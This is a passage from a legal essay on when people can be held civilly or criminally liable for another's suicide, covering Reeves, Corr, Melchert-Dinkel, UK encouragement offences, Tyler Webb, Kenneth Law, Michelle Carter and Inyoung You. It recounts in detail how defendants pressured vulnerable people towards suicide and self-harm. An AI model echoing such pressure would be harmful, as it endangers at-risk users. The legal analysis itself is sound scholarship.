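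The House of Lords held the police liable for Lynch's suicide in 1999. Lord Hoffmann, quoted in *Reeves v Metropolitan Police Commissioner*, reasoned that a duty to prevent a prisoner's suicide would be pointless if the suicide itself always excused a breach. He called it "self-contradictory" to accept the duty and then deny causation because the prisoner had killed himself, but he also stressed that such duties are rare. Lord Hobhouse dissented because Lynch's act was voluntary. The majority gave that fact some weight by holding Lynch 50 per cent responsible for his own death (The Independent, *Wednesday Law Report*, 1999), which halved the damages.

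In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a metal panel struck Thomas Corr on the head at work, leaving him with severe headaches and trouble sleeping. He became depressed and died by suicide six years later. His employer accepted liability for the accident but not for the death, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Widow wins compensation ruling*. The case did not involve a duty to guard against suicide.

The House of Lords found for Corr's widow. *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd* reports that Lord Bingham explained the rule on intervening acts as one of fairness. It is unfair to make a defendant pay for harm that someone else caused, for example by a voluntary, informed decision made as "an adult of sound mind". Corr's decision was not of that kind. Thompsons' *House of Lords held that death by suicide caused by employers* says that he was not insane, but his depression meant that he was not fully responsible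 for his actions. His widow had to show that depression was a foreseeable result of the accident, but not that suicide was. Oliphant (2008) reports in *Corr v IBC* that Lord Scott would have reduced her damages by 20 per cent, but the other four judges made no reduction.

This is easier to satisfy than California's test for careless defendants. A depressed person with badly impaired judgement may still be able to hold back, and under *Tate* the suicide would then be a superseding cause. English judges now treat the freedom of the act as a matter of degree. Devereux Chambers' *Clay v TUI UK Ltd* (2018) lists factors including how foreseeable, unreasonable, deliberate, informed and free the later act was.

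### Why the criminal answer can differ

The House of Lords decided *Corr* a few months after *Kennedy*, and Lord Bingham presided in both. The decisions are compatible because *Kennedy* made an exception for people who are not fully responsible for their actions. *Reeves* is harder to fit with the voluntary-act principle, since the Lords treated a sane man's deliberate act as the result of someone else's carelessness.

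Criminal courts use causation to decide whether to convict someone of a killing, whereas civil courts use it to decide who should bear a loss. The Lords in *Reeves* could therefore hold the police liable for the suicide they were supposed to prevent and still halve the damages for Lynch's death.

California law has a similar gap between civil and criminal liability. Under *Tate*, a person who deliberately torments someone may have to pay damages for a suicide he never wanted. Section 401 of the state's Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, but Croskey held in *McCollum* that the offence requires a specific intention that the person die and direct participation in bringing about the death. A tormentor who never wanted the death would therefore not be guilty under section 401.

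### One cause among many

The strongest objection to all these claims is that a suicide has too many causes for a court to attribute it to one. Four American legal scholars apply this objection to chatbots in Techdirt's *Human Problems*. They discuss Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old whose mother sued the developer of a chatbot he had used. According to the complaint and press reports, he had anxiety and depression, slept badly and had withdrawn from the people around him. The scholars concede that a chatbot might sometimes be a factual cause of a death, but argue that it will rarely be a legal cause, because suicide results from personal, family and social conditions that no court can separate.

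In the saloonkeeper cases, courts imposed liability although drink was neither the sole nor the principal cause of the suicide. California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, under *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). Under this test, a claim can succeed even if the harm had many other causes. Ayanian cites *Mitchell* in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* and predicts that the ChatGPT claims will depend on causation.

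The family must still prove that the defendant's conduct actually contributed to the suicide. Duniway warned that even when someone deliberately inflicts severe distress and a suicide follows, the distress may not have been a substantial factor. Population statistics cannot establish whether it was a substantial factor in one person's suicide, so a court needs evidence of what changed in that person's life and when.

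The scholars' point about legal cause is persuasive in a case like *Nally*, where doctors and parents knew of the danger and the defendants had merely failed to do more, but much less so where the person's vulnerability is the reason for the duty. The police in *Reeves* could not excuse themselves by saying that Lynch was already suicidal, because that was why they had to protect him.

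## Online encouragement and the limits set by free speech, 2005–2025

A stranger who urges someone online to die by suicide rarely owes that person a special duty. If the person freely makes the final decision, a homicide charge will probably fail on causation. Prosecutors have therefore relied mainly on encouragement offences, many of which require no proof that the words had any effect. Because these offences restrict speech, they can conflict with the First Amendment in the United States. The leading American decision on that conflict came from Minnesota in 2014.

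### The Melchert-Dinkel case

William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota man, posed as a suicidal young nurse when he answered posts on suicide websites. According to the Minnesota Supreme Court's decision in *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert–Dinkel* (2014), he gained people's trust, encouraged them to kill themselves, falsely promised to die too, and tried to persuade them to let him watch.

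One of them was Mark Drybrough, a 32-year-old from Coventry, England, who had been ill for many years. In 2005 he posted a question about methods, and Melchert-Dinkel replied with instructions. Drybrough wavered over the following weeks. In his last message he wrote that he was still hoping things might change and was "just not there yet". He died four days later.

Nadia Kajouji, a 19-year-old living in Ottawa, already planned to kill herself when Melchert-Dinkel contacted her in March 2008. He repeatedly tried to persuade her to use a different method and hinted that they should die at the same time. She rejected his method and killed herself that month using the one she had chosen.

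Under Minnesota law, anyone who "intentionally advises, encourages, or assists" another person's suicide faced up to 15 years in prison. Melchert-Dinkel confessed to sending the messages, and in 2011 a judge convicted him on two counts after a trial on agreed facts. The judge found that he had advised and encouraged both people but made no finding on whether he had assisted them.

The judge did not have to decide whether Kajouji or Drybrough would otherwise have lived. That would have been hard to prove for Kajouji, who had made her plan before she heard from him. The evidence was stronger for Drybrough, who was undecided and received both instructions and pressure, but Drybrough had been looking for a method before they met.

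### Why the usual exceptions to free speech did not apply

The First Amendment generally prevents the government from punishing speech because of its content. The US Supreme Court recognises a few long-standing exceptions, and Minnesota argued that three of them covered these messages.

The best-known exception to free speech protection is incitement. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish a speaker who intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Telling an angry crowd outside a shop to smash its windows now can be incitement, but writing that people ought to smash shop windows one day cannot. Minnesota argued that Melchert-Dinkel had urged imminent deaths. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected this argument because suicide was not a crime in Minnesota, England or Canada, so he had not urged lawless action.

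On this literal reading, encouraging suicide can never be incitement where suicide is lawful, even if the speaker wants the person to die immediately and the person does. Justice Croskey had read the test more loosely in *McCollum*, replacing imminent lawless action with imminent suicide. His version suits the subject better, since the state's concern is the death and not a breach of the law. Imminence would still be an obstacle, because weeks of messages can wear down an undecided person even if none of them calls for immediate action.

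The second exception, for speech integral to criminal conduct, comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which a union had picketed a distributor to make it break a state competition law. Suicide was not a crime in Minnesota, so this exception failed there for the same reason as the first. The state also argued that the messages were integral to the crime of assisting suicide. The court called this argument circular because the statute did not require physical help, so the only crime was the speech itself.

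The third exception, for fraud, did not apply either. Melchert-Dinkel had lied about who he was and what he intended, but the US Supreme Court had held in 2012 that lying does not by itself remove constitutional protection. Fraud usually involves lying for money or some other material advantage, and the Minnesota judges saw no such advantage in his case.

A court can recognise a further exception if there is a long tradition of punishing that kind of speech. The state did not argue this in *Melchert-Dinkel*, but a lower Minnesota court had considered the history in 2013, in the prosecution of Final Exit Network, a right-to-die group, over a woman's 2007 suicide. JURIST's *Minnesota court strikes down law against advising suicide* (2013) reports that the judges found no such tradition. The common law cited in *Bowen* is some evidence against that finding, but it depended on suicide being a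 crime, so it only weakly supports punishing the same words now.

### Strict scrutiny and the meaning of "assists"

A state can still restrict protected speech if the law passes strict scrutiny. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly drawn to serve it. The restriction must be necessary to solve a real problem and have a direct causal link to the harm it is meant to prevent.

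Nobody disputed that Minnesota had a compelling interest in preserving life, so the case depended on how much speech each of the three verbs covered. The court defined assisting as giving a person what they need to die by suicide. Words alone can count as assisting if they instruct someone in a method, but moral support and general comfort do not. The court read "another" in the statute to mean a specific individual, so the ban on assisting did not apply to books or public debate. With those limits, the court held that the ban was constitutional.

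The court struck the bans on advising and encouraging suicide from the statute. The ordinary meanings of "advise" and "encourage" include giving information, support or courage, and neither word requires a direct causal connection to a death. The court thought the bans could make it a crime to discuss suicide in general terms with another person, although opinions about suicide are speech on a matter of public concern. It sent the case back to the trial judge to decide whether Melchert-Dinkel had assisted either suicide.

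Prosecutors usually do not have to prove causation for encouragement offences, but the court made a form of causation part of the constitutional test. It considered how closely each kind of speech is connected to suicide in general, without requiring proof that a particular person would have lived without the instructions.

A dissenting justice agreed that the two bans were unconstitutional but thought that assisting required a concrete act, such as supplying materials. He would have reversed the convictions outright because Melchert-Dinkel had only written messages. A commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, *Minnesota Supreme Court Reverses Conviction for Assisting Suicide Online* (2014), called the ruling a half measure because it gave no standard for deciding when speech counts as assistance. Dorf on Law's *Suicide, Speech, and the Constitution* (2014) argued instead that the majority was wrong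 to strike down the ban.

The court assumed that instructions are more closely connected to a death than encouragement is, which is doubtful. A person may already know of a method and be held back only by fear or hope. For that person, being urged on could matter more than information available elsewhere. The court's concern about breadth is more convincing, because a ban on all encouragement could apply to someone who tells a dying friend that she understands his wish to end his life. A narrower law might avoid that problem by covering only people who privately urge suicide on someone they know to be at risk, intending that person to die. The court was not reviewing such a law and did not say whether one would be constitutional.

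In September 2014 the trial judge found Melchert-Dinkel guilty of assisting Drybrough's suicide and of attempting to assist Kajouji's. An appeals court upheld the first conviction in 2015 and reversed the second, although he had treated Drybrough and Kajouji in much the same way.

A jury later convicted Final Exit Network under what remained of the statute, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in *State of Minnesota v. Final Exit Network, Inc* (2016). The group had given guidance to a member who was considering suicide. The ban on assisting suicide covered the group, whose members believed they were helping her, as well as Melchert-Dinkel, who had deceived his victims.

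### California Penal Code section 401

California's Section 401 still contains the verbs that the Minnesota court removed from its own state's law. The Minnesota decision does not bind California's courts, which have left the wording in place but read it narrowly.

In *In re Joseph G.* (1983), two 16-year-olds made a suicide pact and carried it out together in a single act that Joseph controlled. His friend died, but he survived, and a juvenile court found that he had committed murder. The California Supreme Court explained that a defendant who takes an active part in the death is normally guilty of murder, while one who plays a passive part by only providing the means is normally guilty of aiding suicide.

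Under that test, Joseph seemed guilty of murder because he had been in control. But the court held that he was guilty only under section 401, because the pact was genuine and both boys had faced the same risk from the same act at the same time. The exception would not help someone who falsely promises to die, as Melchert-Dinkel did.

*Joseph G.* limited the law of murder and left open how little a person could do and still break section 401. In *McCollum*, Croskey required direct participation, which made the offence much narrower than its wording suggests. In *In re Ryan N.* (2001), another California appeal court confirmed that merely urging someone towards a hypothetical suicide is not enough, and that the defendant must take an active and intentional part in the events leading to a particular suicide.

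This reading brings section 401 closer to Minnesota's ban on assisting and makes it easier to defend under the First Amendment. It also makes the section hard to use against someone who only talks, because a prosecutor would have to show that the conversation amounted to participation, for example that the speaker gave instructions or guided the person through the act.

### British offences that require no result

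Free speech law limits British prosecutors less strictly than the First Amendment limits American ones. The European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows proportionate restrictions to protect health and the rights of others.

Parliament gave section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961 its present wording in the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, partly because of concern about websites that promoted suicide. The Director of Public Prosecutions' *Policy for Prosecutors in Respect of Cases of Encouraging or Assisting Suicide* (2010) lists the offence's two elements as intention and an act "capable of encouraging or assisting" suicide.

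"Capable" means that the prosecution must prove the message could have encouraged suicide, whether or not it had any effect. Someone who posts a plea for strangers to kill themselves can be guilty even if every reader ignores it. The revised Act also covers some acts that could never have worked. If a man urges suicide on someone he believes is desperate, but the account belongs to an undercover reporter, the court judges the message on the facts as he believed them to be. Threats and other forms of pressure count as encouragement.

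Because so many messages could encourage a vulnerable reader, the law separates criminal from innocent speech mainly by intention. A novelist may know that a bleak chapter could affect some readers badly, but she doesn't write it to encourage them to die. Even when prosecutors have enough evidence, they must also decide whether a case is in the public interest.

Section 184 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since 31 January 2024, applies the same structure to self-harm:

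- The defendant must communicate with someone or publish, send or share material, in a way capable of encouraging or assisting another person's serious self-harm.
- The defendant must intend to encourage or assist serious self-harm.
- In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, self-harm is serious if it amounts to grievous bodily harm, the law's term for really serious injury. Several smaller injuries can add up to it.

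A defendant can be guilty even if no one is hurt and even if they had no particular person in mind. Forwarding someone else's post can be enough. The maximum sentence is five years.

A provider of an internet service does not count as the sender of a message merely because the service carried it. This exemption fits a messaging app, which passes on what its users write, better than a chatbot, whose replies come from the developer's own software. After the first conviction under section 184, Forbes Solicitors' *Encouraging self-harm online* (2025) raised the possibility that the next case would involve a chatbot, but prosecutors would still have to find a person or company with the necessary intention.

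The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* repeals section 184 and replaces it with an offence covering any act that could encourage or assist serious self-harm, including physical help. It also adds the rule about mistaken beliefs that already applies to suicide. Ministers had not brought these provisions into force by August 2026. During the Lords debate in March 2026, some peers were worried about people who provide therapeutic support. The government replied that the requirements of intention and capability protect them, and that it knew of no such case in which prosecutors had struggled to decide whether to charge (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

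### The prosecution of Tyler Webb

The first person charged under section 184 was Tyler Webb, of Loughborough, England. He met a 22-year-old woman in an online mental health forum and began messaging her on Telegram. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Prison term for 'legal first' prosecution* (2025) reports that he repeatedly told her to injure herself and then to kill herself while he watched on a video call. She injured herself after one request, and another time attempted suicide and lost consciousness. On 2 July 2024 he spent much of a 44-minute call urging her to try again. When she refused, he told her he would block her, and she went to the police.

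On 12 July 2024, prosecutors charged Webb with encouraging serious self-harm, and they later added a charge of encouraging suicide. He pleaded guilty to both in May 2025. In July a judge at Leicester Crown Court sentenced him to nine years and four months, made up of eight years and two months for encouraging suicide and one year and two months for encouraging self-harm. Because of his mental health difficulties, he will begin the sentence in hospital and move to prison once his treatment ends.

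Neither offence requires a death, so the woman's survival did not weaken the case. Prosecutors used what she had done after Webb's requests as evidence of his state of mind. Her first injury showed him that she would act on what he told her. After watching her attempt suicide, he could not plausibly claim that he thought the later conversations were fantasy or role play. The forum where they met showed that he knew she was vulnerable. She had also recorded one of his calls.

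Later cases have followed a similar pattern. In October 2025 a jury convicted Charlie Johnson and Prince Singh of encouraging girls as young as 16 to self-harm. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Two men jailed for horrific online sexual exploitation of children*, they were the first people convicted of the offence by a jury, and their motive was sexual gratification. In both cases the motive helped show that the defendants wanted the self-harm to happen. Intention would be much harder to prove against someone who replied carelessly or simply agreed with whatever the other person said.

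### Kenneth Law and the boundary with murder

Kenneth Law, a former chef in Ontario, sold lethal products through several websites and shipped them to more than 40 countries. Police first charged him in May 2023 with counselling or aiding suicide, which carries a maximum sentence of 14 years in Canada. By January 2024 he faced 14 counts of that offence and 14 of first-degree murder, with both sets of charges relating to the same deaths in Ontario.

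The murder charges depended on the theory that a person who supplies the means of a suicide has killed the buyer. While Law awaited trial, the Ontario Court of Appeal cast doubt on that theory in another case, *R. v. B.F.* (2024). The Canadian Press' *A timeline of key events in the case of Kenneth Law* (2026) reports that the ruling suggested a supplier might be guilty of murder only if he also "overbore the victim's free will in choosing suicide". This resembles the reasoning in *Stephenson*, where the attacker was responsible because he had destroyed his victim's ability to choose.

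Prosecutors took *B.F.* to the Supreme Court of Canada, and Law's trial waited for the result. The defendant was a nurse convicted of trying to murder her mother and her small child with overdoses of a medicine. The Ontario judges had ordered a new trial on the count involving the mother because she might have taken the dose herself. In December 2025, six of the Supreme Court's nine judges restored that conviction in *R. v. B.F* (2025), finding no evidence that the mother had attempted suicide. They therefore did not need to decide when helping with a suicide can be murder, and *SCC okays jury charge* (Schmitz, 2025) reports that they declined to.

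Four months later Law and prosecutors reached a plea deal. In May 2026 he pleaded guilty to the 14 counts of aiding suicide, and prosecutors agreed to drop the murder charges. British authorities had linked 79 deaths to his products but decided not to charge him, because extradition might take a long time and would probably not lead to a longer sentence.

At a hearing on 27 November 2026, prosecutors asked for a 25-year sentence for Law and the defence asked for 12, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors ask for 25 years for man who sold products* (2026). Prosecutors said that Law had sold to anyone who paid in advance, and that 93 people, 12 of them teenagers, had died. His lawyer, Matthew Gourlay, argued that Law had not caused his customers' difficulties or their decisions to die. The judge is expected to sentence Law in February 2027, and prosecutors will then formally withdraw the murder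 charges.

That argument might well have defeated the murder charges under the Ontario test, because a man who sells to anyone who pays can be indifferent to whether his customers live without overbearing their will. The test could be easier to meet against someone who supplied nothing lethal but spent months exploiting one person's fears. However, the Ontario ruling was about people who supply the means, and Canadian courts have not yet decided whether pressure alone could be enough.

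## Words alone as manslaughter: the Michelle Carter case, 2014–2021

Massachusetts courts have held that words alone can amount to manslaughter, a question Canadian courts left open. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2019) upheld the involuntary manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, to kill himself. She did so only by text message and phone, supplied nothing he used, and was miles away when he died.

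### The messages and the last calls

Carter and Roy met in 2012 while visiting relatives in Florida. They lived in different Massachusetts towns and rarely saw each other, so they communicated mostly by phone. They often discussed Roy's poor mental health, according to Justice Kafker (2019) in *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter*. Between October 2012 and July 2014, Roy tried to kill himself several times, but each time he stopped or sought help.

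At first Carter encouraged him to get treatment. In early June 2014, when she was about to enter hospital for an eating disorder, she asked him to come too. After he refused, she used her messages to help him plan how, where and when he would die, and to assure him that his family would accept it. When he delayed, she scolded him, made him promise to go through with it, and threatened to get him help if he did not.

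Two days before Roy died, Carter told two friends that he was missing, although she was in contact with him. Prosecutors called this a dry run. They argued that she wanted her friends' attention and feared that if he lived, they would find out she had lied.

On the evening of 12 July 2014, Roy, 18, parked outside a shop and began a suicide attempt in his truck. He and Carter, 17, had two unrecorded phone calls around that time, each lasting more than forty minutes. Shortly after the second call, she texted a friend that she had heard moaning and that Roy would not answer her. She did not call emergency services. More than two hours later, she texted Roy's sister to ask where he was, without saying what she knew.

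In September Carter sent the same friend a message saying that Roy's death was her own fault. She wrote that he had got out of the truck because he was scared, and that she had told him to "get back in". The prosecution's case came to depend on that message.

### Why the court allowed a trial

After a grand jury indicted Carter in February 2015, she asked the courts to dismiss the charge. She argued that words can never overcome a person's will to live, so Roy's own decision had caused his death. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected her argument in July 2016. The court only had to decide whether there was probable cause for the charge, which requires much less evidence than a conviction.

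Involuntary manslaughter in Massachusetts requires wanton or reckless conduct, meaning deliberate conduct that is very likely to cause someone substantial harm. The prosecution can show either that the defendant recognised the danger and went ahead, or that an ordinary person in her position would have recognised it. Justice Cordy, who wrote the 2016 opinion, found enough evidence of both. An ordinary person would have recognised the danger of telling a mentally fragile person to resume a suicide attempt, and Carter knew she had some control over what Roy did. Cordy added that Massachusetts had never required a physical act for this crime, though its highest court had never considered a case based on words alone.

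Causation was the harder issue. Cordy drew on two earlier cases in which defendants were charged with manslaughter over self-inflicted deaths.

The first was *Persampieri v. Commonwealth* (Spalding, 1961). Ilario Persampieri told his wife that he wanted a divorce, and she said she would kill herself. He knew that she had tried twice before. He taunted her by saying she wouldn't do it, then loaded a gun for her and told her how to use it. He pleaded guilty to manslaughter for her death and later challenged the conviction. Justice Spalding upheld it because the formal court record showed no legal error. He added that a jury could have convicted on these facts, but the result did not depend on that remark, which concerned the husband's recklessness. He did not discuss whether the wife's decision broke the chain of causation.

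Chief Justice Wilkins (1963) did discuss causation in *Commonwealth v. Atencio*, where three men who had spent the day drinking played Russian roulette and the third, Stewart Britch, died on his turn. The two survivors argued that each man had in effect played a separate game. Wilkins held that a jury could find "mutual encouragement in a joint enterprise", in which case Britch's act was not an independent one. The survivors could be guilty even if they had neither forced him to play nor suggested it. Wilkins distinguished two cases from other states in which courts had acquitted drivers whose opponents died in illegal road races, reasoning that a racing driver's survival depends partly on skill. He also assumed that Britch's voluntary act would have defeated a civil claim by his family, although civil courts are usually readier than criminal courts to impose liability.

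Neither case shows that words alone can cause a suicide. Persampieri provided the weapon, the two survivors took part in the fatal game, and all three men were in the room. Cordy answered the last point by saying that Carter had been virtually present, since she was in constant contact with Roy before and during the attempt. That explains how she could have influenced him from a distance, but she still gave him no physical help.

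Cordy added a requirement that *Atencio* had not imposed, which was that the defendant's pressure must have overcome the victim's will. He found evidence that Carter's pressure had done so, and therefore that Roy's return to the truck was not an independent act that broke the chain of causation. He relied on their relationship, her earlier pressure, Roy's fragile state, and the "coercive quality of that final directive". There was also evidence that Roy would not have gone back unless she had told him to. This reasoning is compatible with the voluntary-act principle and resembles *Stephenson*, except that Stephenson had used violence.

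### Where the trial judge drew the line

Carter chose to be tried by a judge without a jury. Judge Lawrence Moniz convicted her in June 2017 and explained his main findings in court.

Moniz found that Carter's conduct from 30 June to 12 July was wanton and reckless, but that the prosecution had not proved that it caused Roy's death. He regarded Roy's extensive research, obtaining what he needed, choosing the place and beginning the attempt as Roy's own doing. But Roy then got out of the truck, just as he had turned back before, and this broke what Moniz called the "chain of self-causation". Carter, knowing his fears and doubts, told him to get back in, and he did. Moniz found that her instruction caused his death, and that it made no difference that Roy might have killed himself on another day.

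Moniz also relied on Carter's failure to help. He followed *Commonwealth v. Levesque*, in which Justice Cowin (2002) considered manslaughter charges against people who had accidentally started a warehouse fire and not reported it. Six firefighters died. Under *Levesque*, someone who puts another person's life at risk must, unlike a bystander, take reasonable steps to reduce the risk, and recklessly failing to do so can be manslaughter. Carter knew where Roy was, and the local police and fire departments were about half a mile from him. A few days earlier she had obtained phone numbers for his mother and sister. She called nobody and did not tell him to get back out of the truck.

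Carter had a duty to help Roy only because she had sent him back into danger. If prosecutors had not proved that she told him to go back, she would have been someone who listened to a suicide and did nothing, and her failure to help could not have supported the conviction.

Moniz's distinction matters for any long conversation about suicide. Someone can recklessly urge another person to die for weeks without legally causing the death, if that person was already moving towards suicide for reasons of their own. A long transcript may therefore prove the encouragement beyond doubt without proving its effect. Moniz looked for a point at which Roy had turned back, and asked what made him resume. The earlier messages were still useful evidence because they showed what Carter knew about Roy's doubts and why an order from her would influence him.

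Moniz's findings would have pointed to an acquittal if Carter's earlier messages had been so persuasive that Roy never left the truck. That result is awkward, but there is a sound reason to give Roy's moment of doubt so much importance. He had stopped, and he went back after Carter spoke to him, which is much better evidence of what her words did than two weeks of messages to someone who was making his own plans.

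### How good was the evidence of the last instruction?

The sequence depends on the reliability of Carter's September message, which she wrote two months after the death. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, her lawyers Marx, Fick and colleagues (2019) called the message a rambling and uncorroborated account by someone whom the prosecution itself had portrayed as an attention-seeking liar. They added that the medical examiner could not establish exactly when Roy died, so it was uncertain whether Carter had been on the phone at the time.

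Her other messages are a further difficulty. On the night Roy died, she wrote that she had stayed on the line for about 20 minutes and heard only noise and moaning, and she did not mention him getting out. In the September message, she also said that pressure from some of his relatives was a big part of his decision to die.

Kafker replied that Massachusetts law requires little corroboration of a confession. There must be some other evidence that the crime was real, and in a homicide case the victim's death may be enough. Here the prosecution also had Carter's texts urging suicide and phone records of the two calls. Moniz had checked Carter's description of what she heard against photographs of the scene.

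This evidence makes it likely that Carter was on the phone during the attempt, but none of it independently shows that Roy left the truck or what she told him. Moniz still had reasons to believe her. Roy had abandoned earlier attempts, so getting out was consistent with his past behaviour. Carter also had a motive to leave the instruction out of her first messages, and she later deleted texts and lied to the police. The appeal judges asked whether the evidence, viewed in the light most favourable to the prosecution, could support Moniz's finding that she had given the instruction, without deciding for themselves whether she had.

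### What it means to overcome someone's will

Carter's lawyers also pointed out that Moniz had never expressly found she coerced Roy, although the 2016 opinion had made coercion central. Kafker replied that Moniz had said his remarks were not a complete explanation, and that appeal courts presume a trial judge knows the law. His main answer was that a finding of causation at that precise moment "includes the concept of coercion, in the sense of overpowering the victim's will".

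That answer is close to circular, because in 2019 the court inferred coercion from its finding that Roy's return to the truck did not break the chain of causation, after using coercion in 2016 to explain why the chain was unbroken. If every instruction that causes a suicide must have overpowered the person's will, the requirement no longer separates coercion from successful persuasion.

Marx and colleagues quote the legal commentator N. LaPalme, who feared that verdicts would depend on whether a judge found the defendant's words "vicious enough". They also cite C. Adside, who argued that virtual presence has no commonly understood meaning. Teenagers may exchange hundreds of messages a day, and the court never said how much contact makes someone virtually present.

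Kafker acknowledged that causation in suicide cases is "incredibly complex" and relied on the facts. Roy was 18, mentally ill and confused, and had just saved himself. His girlfriend, who was his closest and perhaps only confidant in planning the suicide, had repeatedly pressed him to keep his promise and then badgered him back into the truck.

These are good reasons to think that Carter's instruction made a difference. They are less useful for deciding how strong an influence must be to overcome a person's will, because Roy would have returned to the truck whether he had been persuaded or overpowered. Courts make similar judgements about duress without measuring anything, but the defendant in those cases has usually threatened harm, and the only threat the court identified here was Carter's threat to get Roy treatment. Cordy had declined to set a general boundary and said that courts must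 decide case by case.

### Free speech, the sentence and the end of the case

Carter argued that the conviction punished her for protected speech. Kafker held that her words fell under the exception for speech integral to a crime, which the Minnesota court had refused to apply to Melchert-Dinkel. Unlike the Minnesota offence, manslaughter covers recklessly causing a death by any means, including words, as in Carter's case. Marx and colleagues saw a direct conflict between the two decisions, because both defendants had only communicated with the people who died.

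Kafker added that the conviction would survive strict scrutiny because the state was punishing only reckless pressure that overpowers a person's will to live and results in death. He distinguished this from general discussion of suicide and from end-of-life conversations between a terminally ill adult and a doctor, relative or friend. Marx and colleagues objected that the court had given prosecutors no criteria for telling such cases apart. Courts must therefore use the idea of an overborne will both to identify the cause of death and to limit how much speech the state may punish. If they apply it loosely, they also weaken the protection for speech.

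Kafker also rejected the argument that Carter could not have known her conduct was criminal. He thought *Persampieri* and *Bowen* had given enough warning, although *Bowen* dates from a time when suicide was a crime. He saw no need to decide whether courts should compare a 17-year-old like Carter with a reasonable adult or a reasonable teenager, because Moniz had found that she actually knew of the danger.

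Carter began a 15-month jail sentence in February 2019, according to CBS News' *U.S. Supreme Court Declines To Hear Appeal Of Michelle Carter*. The docket for *Michelle Carter, Petitioner v. Massachusetts* (2019) shows that the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear her case on 13 January 2020. Courthouse News notes that the justices, as usual, gave no reasons. The refusal leaves the Massachusetts ruling in place but sets no precedent, so the ruling does not bind other states. The case prompted proposals in Massachusetts for a separate offence of coercing someone into suicide.

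### Inyoung You and pressure without a final instruction

A second Massachusetts prosecution raised the question of whether months of abuse could amount to manslaughter without a final instruction. Alexander Urtula, a 22-year-old Boston College student, died by suicide on 20 May 2019, the day he was due to graduate. Prosecutors charged his girlfriend, Inyoung You, with involuntary manslaughter. The couple had exchanged 75,337 texts in less than two months, according to the Suffolk County District Attorney's *Young Woman Pleads Guilty to Manslaughter for her Role in Boyfriend's Suicide* (2021). Inyoung You sent 47,130 of them and repeatedly told Urtula to kill himself.

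But on the last morning, according to her lawyers, she begged Urtula to stop when he texted her that he was about to die, told his brother where he was and hurried there herself. In asking the state's highest court to hear the case, the lawyers acknowledged that she had not called 911, although the brother told her to (Stern, Cooper and colleagues, 2021, *Application of Defendant Inyoung You for Direct Appellate Review*).

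Prosecutors argued that Inyoung You had destroyed Urtula's will to live over 18 months, and separately that she was guilty because she failed to get enough help. Judge Christine Roach dismissed the second theory in January 2021. According to Stern and colleagues, Roach found no evidence that You had intentionally failed to act, and rejected the idea that You was guilty because she might have chosen a better way to save him. The Suffolk County District Attorney's *Court Ruling Allows Inyoung You Prosecution to Proceed* (2021) gives a different reason for the dismissal, that You's failure to summon help had not caused the suicide.

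Roach allowed the first theory to proceed. She read *Carter* to permit a conviction when a defendant overcomes someone's will over time, even without "strict temporal proximity" between the words and the death. Stern and colleagues objected that Moniz had found weeks of pressure insufficient in Carter's case. They argued that only the timing of Carter's last instruction had ruled out other explanations, and that no forensic method can reliably establish why a dead person chose suicide.

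Moniz's finding concerned the evidence about Roy, and neither *Carter* opinion rules out accumulated pressure as a cause of suicide. Roach's interpretation was therefore permissible, but it went further than *Carter*, where the court relied heavily on what happened in Roy's final minutes.

There was better evidence that You had created the danger than that Carter had, but no sign that You's last words had pushed Urtula towards death. Roy had a long history of suicide attempts, and Carter had at first urged him to get treatment. Prosecutors said that Urtula became suicidal only because of You's abuse, citing his medical records, his journal and the accounts of friends and relatives. A physician who specialised in suicide told the grand jury that Urtula would not have killed himself without the abuse, but this opinion was never tested at trial.

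Inyoung You pleaded guilty to manslaughter on 23 December 2021, before any trial, and Judge Robert Ullmann gave her a suspended sentence of two and a half years with ten years' probation. By pleading guilty, she gave up an appeal pending before the Supreme Judicial Court, according to Boston 25 News' *Woman charged in suicide death of Boston College student pleads guilty*. The court therefore never ruled on whether months of verbal abuse can make someone guilty of manslaughter for a suicide that she tried, at the end, to prevent.

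## Prosecuting abusive partners for a suicide, 2006–2026

Long before the case against Inyoung You, British prosecutors had argued that years of abuse could cause a suicide. An early attempt in England failed in 2006 because of the meaning of "bodily harm", and the court left the question of causation open.

### Dhaliwal and the meaning of bodily harm

Gurjit Dhaliwal killed herself in February 2005, on an evening when her husband had struck her during an argument. The Court of Appeal's *R v D* (2006), usually known as *R v Dhaliwal*, lists the evidence of earlier abuse, including her diary, statements from relatives, and police and medical records going back to 1994. Most of the abuse was psychological, with occasional assaults. According to psychiatric evidence, repeated physical abuse was the "overwhelming primary cause" of her suicide.

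Prosecutors charged Dhaliwal's husband with manslaughter and with inflicting grievous bodily harm. The usual charge in such cases is unlawful act manslaughter, which requires a crime that carries an obvious risk of some physical harm and causes a death. Hitting her was a crime, and the trial judge, Roberts, thought the prosecution could have relied on it, because if years of abuse had left her in a state where a "last straw" could drive her to suicide, the final assault might have played a significant part in her death.

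Prosecutors chose instead to argue that the abuse as a whole had injured her mind and that this injury was itself grievous bodily harm. Roberts suspected they expected causation to be easier to prove that way.

English courts already treated a recognised psychiatric illness as bodily harm, but not ordinary fear or distress. None of the three experts in the case had met Dhaliwal. One psychiatrist diagnosed a depressive disorder, but another psychiatrist and a psychologist could not diagnose any illness. Prosecutors conceded that no jury could be sure she had been ill, so they had to argue that a lesser psychological injury was enough. The appeal judges refused to extend the law that far, partly because doing so would make the offence too uncertain, and the husband went free without a trial.

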